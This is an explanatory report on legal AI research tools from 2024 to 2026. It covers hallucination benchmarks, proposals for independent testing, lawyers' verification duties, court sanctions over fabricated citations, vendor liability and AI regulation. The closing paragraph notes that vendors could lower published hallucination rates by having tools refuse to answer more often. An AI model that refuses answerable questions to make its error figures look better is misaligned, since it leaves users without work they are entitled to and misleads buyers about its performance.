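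That report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), appeared in October. Vals AI asked three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a control group of lawyers 200 questions about US law. Accuracy counted for half of the overall score, and an answer had to contain "no incorrect elements", much as in the RegLab test. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that all four AI products scored within four points of one another. Alexi said in a press release that its accuracy was 80% and the lawyers' was 71%.

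The lawyers' score is useful because the RegLab study had no human comparison. Lawyers make mistakes too, so a tool's error rate alone does not show whether it makes research worse. But the 71% comes from different questions, so it cannot serve as a baseline for the 2024 results.

The products at the centre of the 2024 dispute were missing from Vals AI's legal research report, so it could not help buyers choose between Westlaw and LexisNexis. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were absent. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor had taken part and then did not want its results made public. When vendors can remove disappointing results, the remaining scores probably make legal AI look better than it is.

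General AI models are easier to test, since anyone can buy access to them. In October 2026, Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026) ranked models on 262 expert-written questions, and the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 75%. The following month, EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reported on a test of how well 23 models serve as a first guide for people with civil legal problems. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services. Vendors of legal products cannot block tests like these, but the results do not show how a model performs inside Westlaw or Lexis+ AI.

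### Proposals from 2026

Guha and colleagues ask who could run public benchmarks of legal AI products. Surani is not an author, but Ho and Christopher Manning worked on both this paper and the RegLab study. The paper concludes that no group has everything the job requires. Vendors have the money and expertise but want to sell their products. Law firms know how lawyers use the tools, but a firm that discovers which tool works best gains an advantage by keeping that to itself. Academics have the technical skill and no product to sell, but they often lack money and access, and journals rarely reward them for repeating an old test on a new product. Public bodies have the right mandate but not enough technical staff.

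Their recommendations depend on the budget. A well-funded institution could copy NIST and do everything itself. With roughly a tenth of the money, it could organise a consortium in which public bodies choose the tasks, academics design the tests, law firms provide funding and legal expertise, and developers give technical support. This partly accommodates Thomson Reuters's position, but keeps vendors away from the decisions they could most easily skew in their favour. An institution with even less money could fund small studies of tools for people who cannot afford a lawyer, since those users are least able to judge the answers.

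Only the NIST model would fully meet the demand for independence, and it is the most expensive. The paper acknowledges that law firms in a consortium might favour tasks that matter to them or insist on delaying publication, but it does not explain how any of these bodies would get access to a product if its owner refused.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, focus instead on how answers are graded. They would split an answer into the claims that could affect what a user does, then check the legal source behind each one. The source must exist, support the claim, apply to the user's situation, be current and have the legal status the answer gives it. For example, an answer must not present a dissenting opinion as binding law.

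Suppose someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A tool might wrongly say yes and cite a real rule on appeal deadlines that sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. Another part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

The RegLab graders would have marked that answer wrong too, but the new scheme has the advantage of recording each kind of failure separately. It could distinguish invented cases from real cases that do not support the claim, which would make the argument over the word "hallucination" much less heated. Grading claim by claim could also be fairer to tools that write long answers, because one false sentence would not decide the whole answer's grade.

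Taranukhin and Shwartz have so far tried the scheme only on 18 short answers they wrote themselves, containing 42 pairs of claims and authorities. The trial shows the labels can separate these kinds of error, but it provides no evidence about any product. The scheme also does not specify who does the grading. A vendor could apply it to questions it chose itself, and an independent tester would still need the vendor's permission to use the product.

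## Who must check AI output: lawyers, vendors or regulators, 2024 to 2026

American lawyers are responsible for what they file, even if someone else or software drafted it. Most states have adopted a version of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and Magesh and colleagues base their argument on two of them. Rule 1.1, the duty of competence, requires "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation". Rule 5.3, the duty of supervision, requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that non-lawyers' work meets the lawyers' own professional obligations. Legal scholars now apply Rule 5.3 to AI tools as well as to assistants.

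A California bar committee told lawyers in 2023 to "understand the risks and benefits of the technology" they use, and the New York State Bar Association's AI task force described a similar duty in 2024. But no legal AI company had published the information lawyers would need to comply. The New York association referred its members to publications about AI in general, which did not give error rates for particular products.

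Magesh and colleagues conclude that lawyers using a legal AI tool must either check every proposition and citation by hand, which undercuts the time savings that justified buying the tool, or rely on it without knowing its risks and neglect their duties of competence and supervision.

### Ways around the dilemma

Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the test questions. At that rate, a lawyer who asks ten questions has about an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucination (1 − 0.83^10), assuming the errors are independent.

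This calculation assumes that every question carries the same risk and that an error in one answer doesn't make an error in another more likely. But errors may cluster, for example when all ten questions concern a doctrine that a court has just overruled. Clustering makes a batch with no errors more likely, but a bad batch will then contain several.

The calculation also assumes that the benchmark rate applies to everyday work, which is doubtful because the researchers chose hard questions. But even at the roughly 10% error rate that Thomson Reuters reported from its internal tests, the chance of at least one error across ten answers is 65%. To bring that chance below 5%, a tool would need an error rate of about 0.5% per answer.

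Checking only a sample of AI answers is not enough for court filings, where a single false citation can lead to a sanction. Suppose two of ten answers contain hallucinations. A lawyer who checks three at random will miss both 47% of the time. Sampling makes more sense for work that can tolerate some mistakes, such as a first sort through a large pile of contracts.

Citation checkers help with some errors. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the free tools of the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records. Its software can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flag those it cannot find. A citator can flag a case that a later court has overturned. But to check whether a real case supports the claim, Hicks recommends "a careful read of the cited case". Citation checkers cannot help with statements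 that have no citation, like those the RegLab team found in some of Westlaw's answers.

The most promising approach is to use the tool only to find cases and then read them. A lawyer would have to read the important cases anyway, so much of the checking takes no extra time. Magesh and colleagues note that searching by meaning may be valuable whatever the system then writes about the results. But reading the cases a tool found won't reveal the ones it missed. Poor retrieval contributed to nearly half of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, so a careful lawyer would also run a conventional search.

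The dilemma is real for anyone who wants to use the answers as written, but less severe for research. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, law students had the chance to correct the AI's output and still worked faster with it on most tasks, so checking does not have to use up all the time saved.

### The American Bar Association's advice

The American Bar Association issued its main ethics guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. The opinion cites the RegLab study's hallucination rates. It advises that a tool designed for legal practice "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives a reasonable basis for trusting the results.

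The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) argues that the study undercuts this advice. It also notes that the opinion calls AI tools "a rapidly moving target", so a lawyer's experience with last month's version may not apply to this month's. Mississippi's bar copied the passage on reduced review into its Opinion 267 and told lawyers to "trust but verify".

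The criticism is largely right about legal research. A tool that hallucinates in 17% of its answers still has a 39% chance of giving five in a row without a hallucination, so a short run of good results proves little. Experience with the tool is also a poor guide for a lawyer who never opened the cited cases. The ABA's passage is easier to defend for its own example, generating ideas, because a bad idea does little harm if the lawyer researches it before using it.

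The opinion also suggests that a lawyer who wants AI summaries of many contracts may not need to review them all by hand if the tool did well on a smaller set. The National Law Review objects that the example ignores how much is at stake, whether the smaller set is representative and whether the vendor changes the tool after the test. The size of the set also matters. If a lawyer finds no errors in 20 summaries, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

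### What courts have done

Courts have continued to hold the lawyer responsible. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-fabricated material in court filings. It had more than 1,300 decisions in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and over 2,000 by November, according to Hicks. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts over 220 cases in US federal courts in the first three months of 2026.

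These totals show that the problem has continued since *Mata v. Avianca*, but they can't be used to calculate how often AI tools fail, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and the database includes only errors that a court noticed. The increase could reflect wider use of AI, closer scrutiny by judges or both.

Fortune sharply distinguished general chatbots from legal tools connected to established databases. Two cases from 2026 show that using a specialist tool does not protect a lawyer who fails to check its output.

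In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit heard an appeal against a prison sentence that the trial judge had increased because the defendant led others in drug trafficking. The judges became suspicious of the brief because its file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", referred to Westlaw's AI platform. All the sources it cited were real, but three of its quotations did not appear in them. It also claimed that an earlier decision had reversed a similar increase, when the court had upheld it.

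Farris's court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, admitted that a staff member had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft. Howe then spent six hours adding to it but did not adequately check the software's output. The Sixth Circuit refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

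The court cited the RegLab study in warning that lawyers must understand how AI tools can go wrong, "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". LLRX cautions that the researchers tested older products and not CoCounsel, so the study supports the court's general warning but does not establish an error rate for the tool Howe used. The court also cited Rule 5.3, because Howe had left his staff to supervise AI-generated work.

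In the second case, *Lifetime Well LLC v. ibspot.com Inc*, two lawyers defending an online retailer filed a motion with at least eight defective citations. Some quotations were inaccurate, and some cases did not support the claims. Judge Kearney (2026) relied on Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. A lawyer can violate the rule through negligence alone.

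The lead lawyer swore that a new law clerk at her firm had mainly used Lexis+ AI and Protégé, another LexisNexis product, for the research. The judge made no finding about which tool, if any, produced the errors. The lawyer had asked the clerk to confirm the citations but had not read the cases herself, and she fired the clerk after the errors emerged. Kearney ordered the lawyer to pay $4,000 of her own money and criticised her for blaming a subordinate. Her local co-counsel had also signed the motion without checking the cases, but the judge gave him only a non-monetary sanction because he had accepted responsibility and taken a course on AI.

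Unchecked work also burdens other people. Kearney's staff had to find the errors, and the opposing lawyers caught one of the false quotations. The ABA Journal reports that some courts now criticise lawyers who fail to spot an opponent's fake citations. A Minneapolis court said in *Nuvola v. Wright* that judges should not be "the last line of defense" against them.

By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had issued their own orders requiring lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. Law360 (2025) reported that Magistrate Judge José Arteaga of Pennsylvania now requires anyone filing a document to identify the AI-generated portions, name the tools and certify that they have checked every citation. If more courts asked for the name of the tool, researchers could start to see which products were involved in errors.

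National rules have changed less. The Kentucky Bar Association's *Federal Court Update* (2026) lists the federal rule amendments due to take effect on December 1, 2026, and none concerns AI in court filings. Judges have mostly relied on existing duties, which cover these errors once someone discovers them.

### When vendors could be liable

Thomson Reuters calls AI errors in court filings "easily avoidable" if lawyers verify the material first. That is true of most individual citations, but relying on lawyers leaves customers to do all the checking. The Model Rules bind lawyers, not software companies, so any legal pressure on vendors has to come from elsewhere.

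Magesh and colleagues suggest that vendors who promise to eliminate hallucinations without defining the word could be sued for false advertising. They cite section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and unfair competition, and write that both customers and competitors may sue under it. They are probably wrong about customers, because in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) the Supreme Court limited these suits to plaintiffs whose reputation or sales were harmed. It excluded businesses that a supplier had misled into buying an inferior product. A rival research company might therefore have a claim, but a disappointed law firm would normally need to rely on contract or state law.

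Federal agencies can also act against misleading claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission has charged investment advisers with making false statements about their use of AI, and the Federal Trade Commission has warned companies against AI claims that lack scientific support. Neither example concerned legal research. A case against a legal vendor might depend on the exact wording of its claims. LexisNexis, for example, limited its guarantee to linked citations.

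Negligence is a less certain basis for holding vendors liable. Magesh and colleagues cite scholars who argue that a developer could be liable for carelessly releasing an AI product with known defects. They also mention a Canadian airline that had to compensate a customer because its chatbot gave him false information. The comparison with legal research is imperfect because the customer had little reason to doubt what the airline told him about its own policies, whereas lawyers have a professional duty to check their sources. A vendor could argue that the lawyer's failure to check caused the harm. Magesh and colleagues give no example of a legal research company losing such a case.

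They also ask vendors to disclose the kinds of questions customers put to their tools. An outside tester could then weight the benchmark questions to resemble ordinary use, which would help settle the dispute over whether the RegLab test was too hard.

### Four ways to regulate AI

Surani and ten co-authors also wrote a law review article on AI regulation in general, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024). They borrow the idea of AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend, to argue that regulations can fail in a similar way, and they describe two kinds of failure.

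The first is regulatory mismatch, when a rule does not serve the value behind it or leads people to act against that value. US employment guidance, for example, considers it a sign of discrimination when a protected group's selection rate is below 80% of the majority's. To meet that threshold, companies often remove information that correlates with a protected trait from their hiring algorithms. They may discard the best predictor of job performance without making the system fairer.

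The second is value conflict, when a rule cannot fully serve two goals at once. For example, an agency needs demographic data to test a system for racial bias, but privacy law requires it to collect as little personal data as possible. When an executive order required 25 federal agencies to assess racial equity, 21 reported problems with data.

The article's leading example of mismatch is dated. The authors doubted that restricting language models would do much to prevent bioweapons, partly because Wikipedia gave pointers similar to ChatGPT's. That comparison is weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026. The example is not needed to support the article's general advice to ask whether a rule would reduce the harm and whether anyone could comply with it.

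The authors apply these tests to four common proposals.

| Proposal | What it would require | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers or users of AI publish information about a system | Some information may be impossible to collect, and agencies need expertise to verify the rest |
| Registration | Developers or users give the government information about certain systems | The criteria for registration may not track risk |
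| Licensing | Companies meet set criteria before developing or releasing certain systems | It could protect large companies from competition |
| Auditing | Auditors verify that a system meets rules or standards | Standards are hard to agree on, and independent auditing is expensive and hard to guarantee |

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues note that no federal agency has the staff and resources to audit AI systems. They recommend that the government explore ways to oversee third-party audits, because relying on outside auditors means trusting their independence and accuracy.

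They also recommend adverse event reporting, in which people report harms after they occur, to collect information about emerging risks. Charlotin's database already does a little of this for legal AI. They advise against creating a single new agency for AI, since at least eight federal agencies already regulate some uses of it. They also warn policymakers not to assume that private bodies can easily turn broad principles into neutral technical standards, because choosing a standard often means choosing between values.

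### Whether caution fits the call for transparency

The 2024 article's caution about broad AI rules is compatible with the call for public testing of legal AI. Magesh and colleagues identify one specific harm and a group of buyers who need to know how often it occurs, and they do not propose a licence or a new agency. The 2024 article also lists performance on public benchmarks as one kind of information a disclosure law could require.

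Legal research also meets some of the conditions under which disclosure works. The article notes that investors benefit from company disclosures partly because analysts interpret them and investors can easily move their money. It also cites research showing that hedge fund disclosure helped sophisticated investors even without government enforcement. Lawyers are fairly sophisticated buyers, and law librarians could interpret disclosures for them. But LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate the market, so a lawyer who learns that a tool performs badly may have few alternatives.

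The dispute over the RegLab test showed that the objections to auditing still apply. Mandatory testing could also cost a startup proportionally more than it would cost Thomson Reuters, and publishing customers' questions could expose confidential information about their clients.

If a disclosure rule required vendors to publish only their hallucination rates, vendors could lower those rates by making their tools refuse to answer more often, as Ask Practical Law AI's results suggest. Buyers would also need to see the share of incomplete answers.
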